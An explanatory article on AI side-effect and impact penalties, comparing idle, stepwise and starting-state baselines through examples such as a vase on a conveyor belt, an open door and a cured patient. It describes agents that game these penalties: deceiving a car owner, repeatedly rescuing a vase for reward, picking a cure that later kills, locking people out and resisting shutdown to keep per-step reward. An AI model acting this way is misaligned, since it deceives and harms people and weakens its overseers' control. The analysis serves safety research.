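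| Idle | leaves the sushi | puts the vase back | keeps the box movable |
| Stepwise | leaves the sushi | keeps the vase safe | keeps the box movable |

Only the stepwise baseline produced the desired behaviour in all three environments. But the unreachability measure led the agent to push the box into the corner with all three baselines, because the measure is insensitive to the size of an irreversible change.

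*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, points out that a suitable deviation measure can reduce the interference and offsetting that a baseline causes. Relative reachability without a discount, for example, hides the fault in the idle baseline. It passed the Vase test because it ignores how long it takes to break a vase, but for the same reason it ignores damage that the agent could slowly repair.

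Krakovna told AXRP that at the time she had thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better than the idle one. The evidence for this was thin, because the two baselines gave different results only in the Vase environment, where undoing the action is always wrong. The experiments included no case where undoing an action is usually right, such as closing a door the agent opened on its way out.

The starting-state baseline's good result in Vase also doesn't carry over to every task. Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes a system that has to paint a car pink. The owner notices the new colour and posts about it online, which changes many computers and many people's minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The system could prevent this by tricking the owner into not noticing. A method that makes the world as similar as possible to the starting state, subject to finishing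 the task, favours the trick. So does a method that compares the world with how it would be if the system had never been active. In Vase, the vase is whole at the start, so the agent has nothing to undo, whereas painting the car has consequences that didn't exist at the start.

### A reward for the rescue, not for the vase

Krakovna later became somewhat less enthusiastic about the Vase test. She told AXRP that the problem could be seen as a fault in the task reward, which rewards the agent once for taking the vase off the belt and deducts nothing if the vase then breaks. The designer wanted an intact vase but rewarded its removal from the belt, which usually keeps it intact.

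Filan pointed out that an agent with such a reward would want to push the vase off, put it back and push it off again as many times as possible. Krakovna said this had happened in the first version of the environment. She fixed it in what she called a "hacky" way, by arranging the belt so that once the agent puts the vase back, the vase is always ahead of the agent and out of reach. She expected that in a more realistic environment, an agent could keep moving the vase on and off.

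Before this repair, an agent without any impact penalty would also have put the vase back, to earn the reward again. With the repair, putting the vase back earns nothing, so the penalty is the only remaining reason to do it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about the idle baseline, even though the reward was badly designed.

The criticism shifts the problem to whoever designs the task reward. If the reward should define success and the impact penalty should only discourage unnecessary changes, the reward must include an incentive to protect the rescued vase. A designer could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact. This is easy for a vase, but the consequences of most useful tasks are much harder to list.

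### The cured patient

Lindner and colleagues attribute offsetting to a gap between what the designer rewards and what the penalty covers. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, even though the task is done for its consequences. Except in simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, so most get a reward of zero by omission. The impact penalty still applies to all of them because they differ from the baseline.

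Filan raised the problem on AXRP, using the example of a cure for cancer. People develop a cure so that patients will live longer and do things with the extra time. The good consequences of an invention like the internet are even harder to specify in advance, because they include whatever people later decide to do with it.

Suppose the agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died. In the idle world he is dead, so any future task that needs him alive is worth nothing. Suppose there are also ten equally likely jobs to do in his house and garden, each worth 0.9 to the reference agent. After he recovers, the patient gives away his piano and cuts down an apple tree, which makes two of the jobs impossible. Their average value falls from 0.9 to 0.72, so the agent loses 0.18β because of the patient's decisions, and it may lose more as he goes on living.

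A designer can describe the desired result for a rescued vase in a few words because the vase stays where it is, but a cured patient keeps changing the world, and each change that closes an option counts against the agent that cured him. Comparing the outcome with an idle baseline does not separate these changes from the agent's side effects, because none of them would have happened if the agent had stood idle. Krakovna agreed that the two can be hard to tell apart. She contrasted a longer life, an intended effect of a cure, with pollution from a new power station, which the agent should clean up.

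Removing the discount solved the problem in Vase, but it doesn't solve this one. The agent incurred no penalty for rescuing the vase because it could still break the vase afterward. By the same reasoning, saving a patient incurs no penalty on future tasks that require him to be dead only if the agent could still kill him. Publishing a cure is harder to undo than either rescue, since nobody can make every doctor forget it. The agent can then no longer reach a world without the cure, so even the undiscounted measure penalizes it for publishing. If the task reward is only for finding the cure, the agent does better to keep it secret.

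With the stepwise baseline, the living patient becomes part of the comparison world as soon as the treatment has worked. Nothing he does afterwards counts against the agent, and killing him would be a new deviation, so the baseline removes the incentive to undo the cure later. The agent can still have an incentive to choose a cure that undoes itself. Filan worried about an agent that finds some trick to do "technically what we want" while leaving people unable to use the result. Suppose one drug cures the cancer, while another cures it and then kills the patient on the day the cancer would have killed him. If the penalty includes a prediction of what follows from each action, the second drug has the smaller impact, because it leads to a world more like the one without treatment.

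In the post she published as Vika, Krakovna suggested a compromise between the two baselines for when the designer can't write a better reward. Each time the agent receives a task reward, the idle copy restarts from the agent's current state and takes only no-ops. After the rescue, the vase is then intact beside the belt in the idle copy's world too, so the agent has no reason to put its own vase back. Krakovna corrected a reader's summary that described the rewarded state itself as the new baseline. That would be a starting-state baseline, and the agent would again have a reason to stop other people from changing things. In the medical example, the restarted idle copy starts with the patient alive and free to give away his piano.

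The compromise depends on rewards that are rare and mark real achievements. If the designer also gives the agent small rewards for progress, as is common in reinforcement learning, each reward restarts the comparison and the baseline becomes nearly stepwise. Each restart also removes earlier damage from later comparisons, so the method has to predict delayed effects at every restart and at the end of the episode.

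Some tasks also have no clear point of completion. An agent that works on a cancer cure might receive its reward when a drug passes a trial, when the first patient recovers or when hospitals begin to use it. If the comparison restarts when the drug passes the trial, the idle copy may start with a drug that nobody has agreed to produce, and everything the agent does to get it to patients counts as impact. On AXRP, Krakovna described restarting at completion as another hacky solution and said she had no good answer to the problem of beneficial later effects.

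## Delayed effects and restarting the comparison at every step: the door left open

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is falling but still intact, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step. The stepwise baseline replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing, so at every step the vase is in the same condition in the comparison world as in the real one, and the agent is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues use this example in their 2020 paper to criticise the baseline they had favoured in 2019.

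The example depends on the deviation measure. If the measure records only whether the vase is in pieces, it doesn't detect the fall. A measure of the agent's abilities would detect it immediately, because the agent can't catch the falling vase and so can no longer do any task that needs it intact.

An ability measure misses damage that the agent can still prevent for a while after the action that causes it. Suppose a robot turns on a bath tap, and the bath overflows ten steps later. Until then the robot can turn off the tap in a single step, so it has lost almost none of its abilities. When the water ruins the ceiling below, a no-op at that step would have led to the same damage. The robot therefore incurs only a tiny penalty for turning on the tap and none for the ceiling.

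### Predicting what follows if the agent stops

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which predicts what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. At each step, the algorithm makes two predictions, one from the state the agent has just reached and one from the state it would have reached with a no-op. The vase breaks in the first prediction and stays whole in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go.

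The AUP method compares the two predictions at a single later time step. This is simple to compute, but it misses anything that happens afterwards. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the predictions at every step, using what they call the rollout value of a state:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s, and V(sₖ) is the agent's ability to do some task from there. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

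Suppose a task is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. If the vase breaks k steps into the prediction, the rollout value is 1 − γᵏ instead of 1, so the agent loses γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.81 if the vase breaks after two steps, 0.12 after twenty and 0.005 after fifty. A single comparison ten steps ahead would count the first of these breakages in full and ignore the other two. Comparing every step misses no damage in principle, but the loss is almost zero when the damage takes fifty steps to appear. Naiff and Goel list the choice of a long enough window among the unsolved problems of this baseline.

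In a deterministic environment, the program can compute the sum recursively as RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s)), where I(s) is the state after one no-op. The 2018 paper prints this formula with 1 − γ in front of both terms, which doesn't match its own definition. If V is always 1 and γ = 0.9, the printed version gives about 0.11 instead of 1.

Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout assumes the agent does nothing after its next action. When an agent considers a jump, for example, the rollout leaves out its plan for landing, so it always predicts a bad landing. They suggest predicting what the agent would do under its current policy.

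### The door, state by state

Inaction rollouts catch the falling vase, but the 2020 paper describes a delayed effect that they handle badly. An agent is at home and has to go to the store. Krakovna and colleagues give the example six states:

- x_H: the agent is in the house, with the door shut and the vase whole.
- x_OV: the agent is outside, the door is open and the vase is whole.
- x_OB: the agent is outside, the door is open and the wind has knocked over the vase.
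- x_CV: the agent is outside, the door is shut and the vase is whole.
- x_SB: the agent is at the store and the vase is broken.
- x_SV: the agent is at the store and the vase is whole.

The agent has to open the door, which takes it from x_H to x_OV. If it then does nothing, the wind breaks the vase and the state becomes x_OB. If it closes the door, it reaches x_CV and can go on to x_SV.

With the stepwise baseline, the algorithm compares opening the door with staying inside. The prediction from x_OV contains a broken vase because the agent is predicted to stand outside and never close the door. The agent therefore receives a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door.

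At x_OV, the vase would break after a no-op, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away and letting it break. Closing the door would save the vase, but it takes time, earns no reward and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

Suppose γ = 0.9, reaching the store is worth 1, and closing the door adds one step to a two-step trip. The only future task requires the vase and is worth 1 while the vase is whole. The wind breaks the vase one step into the prediction, so the loss for opening the door is 0.9, or 0.81 after discounting.

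| | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the store | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Stepwise penalty for opening the door | 0.81β | 0.81β |
| Stepwise penalty for what follows | 0 | 0 |
| Future-task reward at the store, with an idle reference agent | 0 | 0.73β |

The stepwise penalty is the same in both columns, so the agent leaves the door open to save a step. If β is above 1, it never leaves the house, because the penalty for a vase it could easily have protected outweighs the value of the trip. No value of β makes it go to the store and close the door. These figures are for a measure that ignores gains. AUP would make the agent even less likely to close the door, since it also penalizes keeping a vase that would otherwise have broken.

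With the idle baseline, the comparison world is the house at x_H, where the door is shut and the vase is whole. An agent that arrives at the store with the vase broken can't do the future task, while one that closed the door can. The agent closes the door for any β above about 0.11, if we ignore the auxiliary reward it collects on the way.

The suggestion from Lindner and colleagues would help with the door, but only if the agent commits to a whole policy in advance. If the prediction follows the agent's own policy and that policy includes closing the door, the vase survives in the prediction and there is no penalty for opening the door. But once the agent is outside, it has already avoided the penalty, and if it is free to change its policy, it can save a step by leaving the door open.

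### The red light and the return to the idle baseline

Krakovna has also described a car driving along a straight road. It accelerates at the start and then keeps a constant speed unless the agent brakes. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The prediction made at the start includes a collision, so the agent incurs a penalty for accelerating, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to brake. The idle baseline compares the collision with a world in which the car never set off.

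Armstrong commented that the example showed a need for more information about what things mean to people, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon startled into flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should determine which matters more. She expected a measure based on options to give the pedestrian's death more weight, because it removes more options. This keeps the baseline and the deviation measure separate, but it relies on the measure to reflect human priorities with little added information about them.

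The 2020 paper recommends the idle baseline because of the door example. It derives the argument from the definitions, and its experiments don't include a door or compare the two baselines. Not all researchers have followed the recommendation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalize one action several times and never penalizes doing nothing. Both are advantages, but the second also lets the agent leave the door open, because doing nothing at x_OV is the harmful choice and incurs no penalty.

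### Which effects should the agent undo?

Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt are both kinds of offsetting, since the agent reverses its own earlier action. The agent should close the door but not return the vase. The stepwise baseline discourages both actions and the idle baseline encourages both, so each gets one case wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the cases by asking whether an effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the store. Nobody wanted the draught or the broken vase, so the agent should prevent them. On the conveyor belt, the task was to keep the vase from breaking, and an agent that puts it back on the belt undoes what the designer asked for.

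They propose using the idle baseline, which allows all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that belong to the task. They admit that a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they think it's reasonable to expect a task reward to specify which effects are part of the task, because that is part of saying what the agent should do.

In practice, the designer would reward every state in which the task remains done. In the vase example, the agent could receive a reward of 1 for each step on which the vase is whole. In the earlier calculation, putting the vase back raised the agent's future-task reward by about 0.11β. If the vase breaks three steps later, the agent now also loses all the rewards from that step on, worth 7.29 with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore doesn't put the vase back for any β below about 67.

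### Objections to rewarding a task that stays done

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. One is that the states after a task is complete can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it maintain those states despite the harm.

Suppose the rescued vase stands in a hall where children are about to play and will knock it over. The agent could lock the hall, which would reduce its average ability to do future tasks by 0.3 and so incur a penalty of 0.03β per step at γ = 0.9. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact, so it locks the children out unless β is above about 33. This wouldn't count as interference under the formal definition, which sets the task reward to zero before checking what the agent does.

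A smaller reward would help here. A reward above about 0.015β per step is enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back, and one below 0.03β is too small to make it lock the hall. But the designer would need to know both figures in advance, and in another house the second might be lower than the first. The objection shows only that the designer has a new quantity to tune, not that a suitable reward never exists.

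Lindner and colleagues also point out that many tasks have no distinct completed state. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded in proportion to the production rate. This task never ends, so the designer can't separate the states in which it is done from those in which it is under way.

Their remaining objection is that rewarding the agent at every step gives it a reason to avoid being turned off. An agent that receives its whole reward on completion loses nothing if someone then turns it off. If it instead receives 1 per step for as long as the vase is whole, it stands to lose future rewards worth 9 when discounted at γ = 0.9.

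The future-task method may offer a partial solution to this last problem. The factor D gives waiting and stopping the same value in the auxiliary reward. A designer could do the same for the task reward by giving 0.1 for each step on which the vase is whole and a final reward of 1 if it is whole when the agent stops. An agent beside a safe vase would then be indifferent to being turned off. It would still resist if the designer made the final reward depend on what happened to the vase afterward and the agent expected the vase to break without its protection.

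No one seems to have replied directly to the three objections. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

### Other ways to separate the door from the vase

Lindner and colleagues sketch an approach based on a causal graph, a diagram that shows which events cause which. If the task is to reach a goal state, the task's consequences are whatever that state causes. The new baseline would stop the agent from interfering with those consequences but let it undo everything else. The agent may close the door, since being at the store doesn't break the vase at home. But taking the vase off the belt keeps it whole, so the agent may not put it back.

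Besides requiring a causal graph, this rule protects too many effects. A power station, for example, produces both electricity and smoke. If the task is to build one, the rule treats both as consequences of the goal, so it would stop the agent from cleaning up the smoke. Lindner and colleagues regard the extension to tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

Naiff and Goel consider separating the cases by time. The agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps, instead of choosing one action and assuming that it will then do nothing. It compares the result with an idle baseline that restarts from the current state and lasts τ steps. If τ is 10, the trip to the store fits inside the window, so the agent has a reason to close the door, but it has no reason to undo what it did last year.

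Naiff and Goel argue that undoing old changes is especially dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose an agent built a footbridge years ago and a family then bought a house on the far bank. Removing the bridge would bring the river closer to its idle state but cut the family off. The window prevents this, but it misses effects that appear after τ steps, and it doesn't protect the vase on the belt, which the agent can rescue and put back within ten steps. Naiff and Goel accept some undesirable offsetting like this and suggest that it may not be too bad over short periods. That depends on the task, since an agent that undoes its work within a minute is useless.

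They also describe a penalty that Charlie Griffin and others proposed in 2022, which depends in the end only on the final state. At each step, the agent incurs

γ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

where d is the distance from the baseline. When the penalties are discounted and added up over an episode of T steps, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only γᵀ · d(s_T; s′_T) is left if the agent starts at the baseline. Suppose the distance is 1 while the door is open and 0 while it is shut. Opening the door costs 0.9, and closing it one step later gives back 1, or 0.9 after discounting. The total is exactly 0.

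The agent can therefore make temporary changes without penalty, as long as it reverses them. This is the right result for the door, but an agent that locked a visitor in for an hour and then let them out would also incur no penalty, unless the description of the final state recorded the confinement. With an idle baseline, the agent would still have a reason to put the rescued vase back before the end.

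### A robot that pays to limit itself

Another criticism of the stepwise baseline is that it can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. Armstrong argued in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) that impact penalties can have this effect. The environment, or another agent in it, can then extract reward from the agent and give it nothing of value in return.

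In his example, a robot moves north, south, east or west, or stays put, and gets a reward the first time it steps on a blue button. The penalty is AUP with a single auxiliary goal, stepping on a red button. The blue button is eight steps away in a straight line, and the red one is three squares south of the middle of that line. The robot starts and finishes seven steps from the red button and passes within three steps of it.

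AUP penalizes every change in the robot's ability to reach the red button. A move from n steps away to n − 1 adds a penalty of γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ. If we add these penalties without further discounting, most terms cancel, leaving γ³ − γ⁷ on the way in and the same on the way out. At γ = 0.9, the total penalty is 0.50. If the blue button is worth 1, reaching it in eight steps is worth 0.43, so the robot does better by staying where it is.

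Now suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for the next twelve turns, without using up a turn. The quickest way to the red button is then to wait above it until the block ends and go south three times, which takes fifteen steps. The penalty for the block is γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or 0.27. After that, walking to the blue button adds no penalty. The robot has to wait for the block to end whether it takes a step or stays put, so it needs the same number of turns to reach the red button either way.

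With the block, the trip is worth 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, so the robot now goes. It could give up as much as 0.16 to get the block and be no worse off than if it had stayed put. The robot never meant to go south, so it would be giving up reward to change what it could have done, which Armstrong calls a restriction on its counterfactual actions. The block also defeats the purpose of the penalty, which would otherwise have kept the robot from moving.

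Armstrong shows that the same thing happens when AUP uses the idle baseline or the starting-state baseline, so the example is not a reason to go back to the idle baseline. In both cases, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot gains by making sure that it can't reach the button any sooner. In a follow-up post, he traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure's dependence on the best the agent could do with its available actions, not to restarting the comparison at every step.

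The future-task reward with an idle reference agent avoids this problem. In a deterministic world, each task is worth the smaller of the agent's value and the reference agent's. A block can only lower the agent's value, and it doesn't affect the reference agent, which stood idle and never blocked itself. The agent therefore can't raise its future-task reward by limiting itself. Ignoring gains doesn't prevent the problem without the idle baseline. Under stepwise relative reachability, a robot that had to pass the red button twice would receive a penalty of 0.25 each time it moved away, or 0.50 in total, while the penalty for permanently blocking itself from moving south would be 0.48.

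Turner replied that the incentive may sometimes be useful, because an agent that gives up its general abilities may gain power only in the narrow way its task requires. He still thought the example pointed to a key problem in measuring impact. Another reply was that the inconsistency depends on treating the block as something outside the environment. If the description of each state includes whether the robot has blocked itself, the reward is an ordinary function of the state and the robot has consistent preferences. Armstrong made the same observation in a follow-up but did not find it very reassuring, because the robot behaves identically under either description and nobody wants its reward to depend on whether it has blocked itself.

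### Why the idle baseline needs a clock

Despite the door example, the stepwise baseline has one technical advantage. The agent can compute it from the previous state alone, without knowing how it reached that state. This is called the Markov property, which standard reinforcement learning relies on. Q-learning, for example, needs the reward for an action in a given state to be the same every time the agent takes it.

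The idle baseline lacks this property. Suppose the agent is holding a dish of sushi that a diner would have eaten at step 8. At step 3, the idle reference agent can still do tasks that need the sushi, but at step 12 it can't. The agent's situation is the same at both times, but its future-task reward is different, so computing the reward requires knowing how many steps have passed.

The simplest solution is to include the time in the description of the state. In an episode of 20 steps, this multiplies the number of states by 20, which is usually manageable in a gridworld. The multiplier grows with the length of the task, so an agent that works for months would have far more states to learn about.

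Krakovna proposed drawing one state at random from the idle copy's predicted future and using it as the baseline for the whole episode. The agent then doesn't need a clock, but the baseline stays fixed, as the starting-state baseline does, and this can bring back interference. In the earlier two-state example, the sushi is there in x₀ and gone in x₁. If the draw gives x₀, an agent that holds the dish back has an average value of 0.95, against 0.45 for one that lets the diner eat. If the draw gives x₁, holding the dish back gives 0.45 and letting the diner eat gives 0.50. Holding the dish back is better on average whenever x₀ has a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. In a 20-step episode with a uniform draw, the sushi has to survive for only two steps to pass that threshold.

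She also proposed computing a single penalty at the start. The algorithm picks a random number N, predicts the states that the agent's policy and the idle policy would each reach after N steps, and compares them. Both worlds have run for the same time, so the agent gets no credit for sushi that the diner would have eaten. But the algorithm has to predict the result of every action the agent might take, whereas an inaction rollout only needs to predict the result of no-ops.

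The compromise she suggested for the vase on the belt, restarting the idle copy each time the agent receives a task reward, also works for the door. The agent receives no reward until it reaches the store, so when it decides whether to close the door, the comparison world is still the undisturbed house. If the wind would break the vase only after the agent had arrived, the method would rely on an inaction rollout at the restart to detect the damage. This hybrid is further from having the Markov property than the idle baseline, because the agent has to remember both the state in which it last received a reward and the number of steps since then.

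## Chance and backup causes: the visitor who may break the vase

The proof that an agent with no task does best by standing idle holds only in a deterministic world. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case involving chance. An agent is in a room, and its default policy is to stay where it is. A person walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person would knock it over, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases.

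### Why idling stops being the best policy

Suppose the only future task needs an intact vase. Ignoring distances, the task is worth 1 if the agent and the reference agent both have a usable vase, and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm simulates the two worlds independently, the visitor has a separate 10% chance of breaking the vase in each. When the agent stands idle, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the task's expected value is 0.81. When the agent blocks the visitor, only the reference agent's vase is at risk and the expected value rises to 0.9, so an agent with no current task gains by interfering.

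The deterministic proof assumed that an idle agent is always in the same state as the reference agent. Here, two idle copies end up in different states 18% of the time. In half of those cases, the agent has lost a vase that the reference agent still has, and its reward falls as if it had broken the vase itself. This happens because the formula for the value of a shared task multiplies the two agents' probabilities, which treats their outcomes as independent.

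More generally, if the visitor breaks the vase with probability p, idling is worth (1 − p)² and blocking is worth 1 − p. The agent therefore gains p(1 − p) by blocking. This incentive to interfere is zero when the visitor's behaviour is certain and largest, at 0.25, when p is one half and the visitor is least predictable.

One possible fix is to average each copy's ability first and then take the smaller average. Idling and blocking are then both worth 0.9. But Krakovna and colleagues want to compare with one specific course of events, not an average over all of them. One case that shows why is an agent that keeps the visitor out and then takes a shortcut that breaks the vase one time in ten.

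| What the agent does | Independent random events | Shared random events | Smaller of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands idle | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blocks the visitor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blocks the visitor, then breaks the vase one time in ten | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

With averages, the last agent gets full credit even though it breaks vases that the visitor would have left alone. Only the middle column gives the agent a good reason to be careful and no reason to block the visitor. This is awkward because comparing predicted probabilities was the most promising way to handle chaotic environments.

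### Giving both worlds the same luck

A simulator generates its random events from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Krakovna and colleagues propose conditioning on this seed. An interference incentive would then exist if, for a given seed, some policy did better than the baseline policy with no task. If both worlds use the same seed, the visitor breaks the vase in both or in neither, as in the middle column.

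Fixing the seed makes the world deterministic, so the original proof holds for each seed, and averaging over seeds preserves the result. Idling and blocking the visitor tie in the table only because the table has a single task. Suppose we add a second task that requires a broken vase, where breaking a vase takes one step and γ = 0.9. That task is worth 0.91 to an idle agent and 0.90 to one that blocked the visitor, so idling is strictly better.

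Even in a simulator, using the same seed may not give the visitor the same random numbers in both worlds. Many programs draw all their random numbers in order from one sequence. If the agent crosses the room and the program draws a number to decide whether it slips, the visitor gets the next number instead of the one he would have had. The programmer can give the visitor his own sequence, but must then decide in advance which events count as the same in both worlds.

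Krakovna and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to apply their proposal outside simulated environments. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that the answer was "not very satisfying" and the question was still open. The real world has no random seed that a designer can set. Even if the agent knows that visitors break the vase one time in ten, the comparison requires it to know whether this visitor would have broken it on this visit, and nobody can observe that once the agent has blocked the door.

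### A visitor who is certain to break the vase

Now suppose the visitor is certain to break the vase at step 5, and the agent breaks it at step 3. The 2020 paper doesn't discuss this case, but its formulas give a definite answer.

Each step before the end of the task has a weight of 1 − γ, or 0.1, and step T has a discount of 0.9ᵀ. If we count a lost task as 1, the agent loses 0.1 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or about 0.14, at steps 3 and 4. From step 5 onwards the reference agent has no vase either, so the agent loses nothing more. If the vase would otherwise have survived, the losses would have continued indefinitely and added up to 0.9³, or about 0.73.

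When the task ends also matters, because the final state has a weight of 1 instead of 0.1. If the task ends after step 5, the final comparison shows no loss. If it ends at step 4, just before the visitor acts, the total loss is 0.73 again.

Suppose the agent gains 0.08 by taking a route through the vase. Any β above about 0.11 deters it if the vase would otherwise survive, but β has to be above about 0.58 if the visitor is coming. A designer who tuned β with no visitors might therefore set it too low to stop the agent from breaking things that a visitor may break anyway.

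The smaller loss is defensible, since the agent deprived the owner of only two steps' use of the vase. But it depends on a prediction about the visitor that nobody can check, because the vase is already broken when he arrives.

The predictions can also be self-fulfilling, so the same penalty can lead to different outcomes. Suppose two cleaning robots share a room, and each would save a little time by driving through the vase. If each predicts that the other will break it anyway, neither loses much by breaking it, so both drive through. They both go round if each expects the other to do so, because a robot that broke the vase would then face the full loss.

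### An AI that another AI would have replaced

The never-switched-on baseline has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company's AI deletes a useful archive at step 3. If nobody had switched it on, the company would have bought a rival product, which would have deleted the archive at step 5. As long as the comparison copy can still attempt future tasks, the loss is again 0.14. If the rival would have deleted the archive k steps after the AI did, the loss is 0.9³ × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), or about 0.47 when k is 10.

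Operators could commit in advance not to restart their own machine after a failed start signal, but they can't make that commitment for a competitor. If several firms are about to release similar systems, removing any one of them would leave almost the same damage. Each system then incurs only a small penalty, although together they cause all the damage. The idle baseline avoids this only if the owners would keep a machine that does nothing. If they would replace it with a rival product, that product appears in the idle world too.

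A designer could stipulate that no replacement arrives, but the comparison would then be with an invented world rather than with what would have happened. Philosophers face a similar choice when they try to define harm.

### Harm as being worse off

Richens, Beard and Thompson write in *Counterfactual harm* that the most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms someone if they are worse off than they would have been without it. If being well off means being able to do future tasks, and the alternative to the act is doing nothing, this account is very close to a comparison with an idle agent.

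Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, report that the philosopher Ben Bradley considers two problems very serious. One is pre-emption, in which an event causes something that a backup cause would have brought about anyway. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack leaves him no worse off, and the account implies that it didn't harm him. When the agent breaks the vase two steps before the visitor would have, the agent's act corresponds to the heart attack and the visitor's to the cannonball.

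The other problem is omission. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman only failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

Some philosophers define harm without the comparison. In Elizabeth Harman's account, as Richens and colleagues describe it, one harms a person by causing pain, disease, disability, death or a similar bad state. Richens and colleagues object that defining "causing" still requires a comparison, and that a person can be harmed without ending up in a bad state, as when someone steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot and the winner is still rich.

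### Choosing a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparative account but express it in a structural causal model. Such a model computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. One finds what would have happened by changing the action and keeping the noise the same. The noise terms therefore serve the same purpose as the random seed, if the right causal model is available.

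The harm of an action a with outcome y is the expected value, given what actually happened, of

max(0, U(default action, y\*) − U(a, y))

Here U is the utility of the affected person, and y\* is the outcome that the default action would have produced. As in relative reachability, gains don't cancel losses. The agent then maximises its utility minus λ times the harm, which has the same form as an impact penalty. The main difference is that the formula requires knowledge of what people value, which researchers hoped impact measures could largely do without.

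To show what the measure adds, Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at recovery rates can't tell them apart. But 10% of patients given treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.2) die when they would have survived untreated, while treatment 1 kills no one.

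They also consider an AI that manages an investment for Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An agent that dislikes risk never makes the clever trade, and if its dislike is strong enough, it cancels the investment. Like the agent that blocks the visitor, it treats changes in the outside world as its own doing. An agent that is averse enough to harm makes the trade, because Alice gains $10 in every possible market.

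In this approach, the question of whether an agent did harm includes a default action for comparison, which need not be doing nothing. A friend who keeps her own golf clubs does no harm, because keeping them is the natural default. But a shop assistant does harm by withholding clubs that a customer has paid for, because the default there is to hand them over. A robot that stands by while a visitor breaks a vase normally does no harm, but it might if someone had hired it as a guard.

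To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues introduce path-specific harm, which leaves out effects that pass through chosen variables. In their example, Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have. To find the direct harm, they imagine that Alice doesn't rob Bob but keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve doesn't rob him either. Bob then still has his property, which means Alice harmed him. If we treat the visitor the same way, the vase survives in the comparison world and the agent's loss rises from 0.14 to 0.73.

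The designer still has to decide when to use this version. Richens and colleagues give two cases with the same causal diagram. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They think direct harm is the relevant measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting, so the diagram alone can't determine which measure to use. In the shooting, Alice acted because of what Eve would otherwise have done, so an agent's reasons may matter as well as its effects.

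### Choosing a default utility

Beckers and colleagues specify a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for that person than the default level.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Strict harm has a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. Here, an act causes an outcome if changing the act while holding some other variables at their actual values changes the outcome. An act can therefore cause an outcome that would have happened without it. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

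Under this definition, the agent harmed the owner by breaking the vase, even though the visitor was on his way. The visitor didn't break the vase, because he found it already broken. If we hold fixed that he didn't break it, the vase would have survived without the agent's act. The harm is strict because the owner would have been no worse off if the agent hadn't broken the vase. If the visitor would otherwise have smashed the table as well as the vase, the agent still did harm, but not strict harm.

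Under this definition, the agent harms the owner if it stands idle while the visitor breaks the vase, provided it could have blocked him. To count the visitor's act as harmful, we have to set the default at an intact vase. But then the agent's idling, rather than blocking, also caused the vase to end up broken rather than intact. Penalizing harm in this sense would give the agent a reason to block visitors, which is the interference that the reference agent was supposed to prevent.

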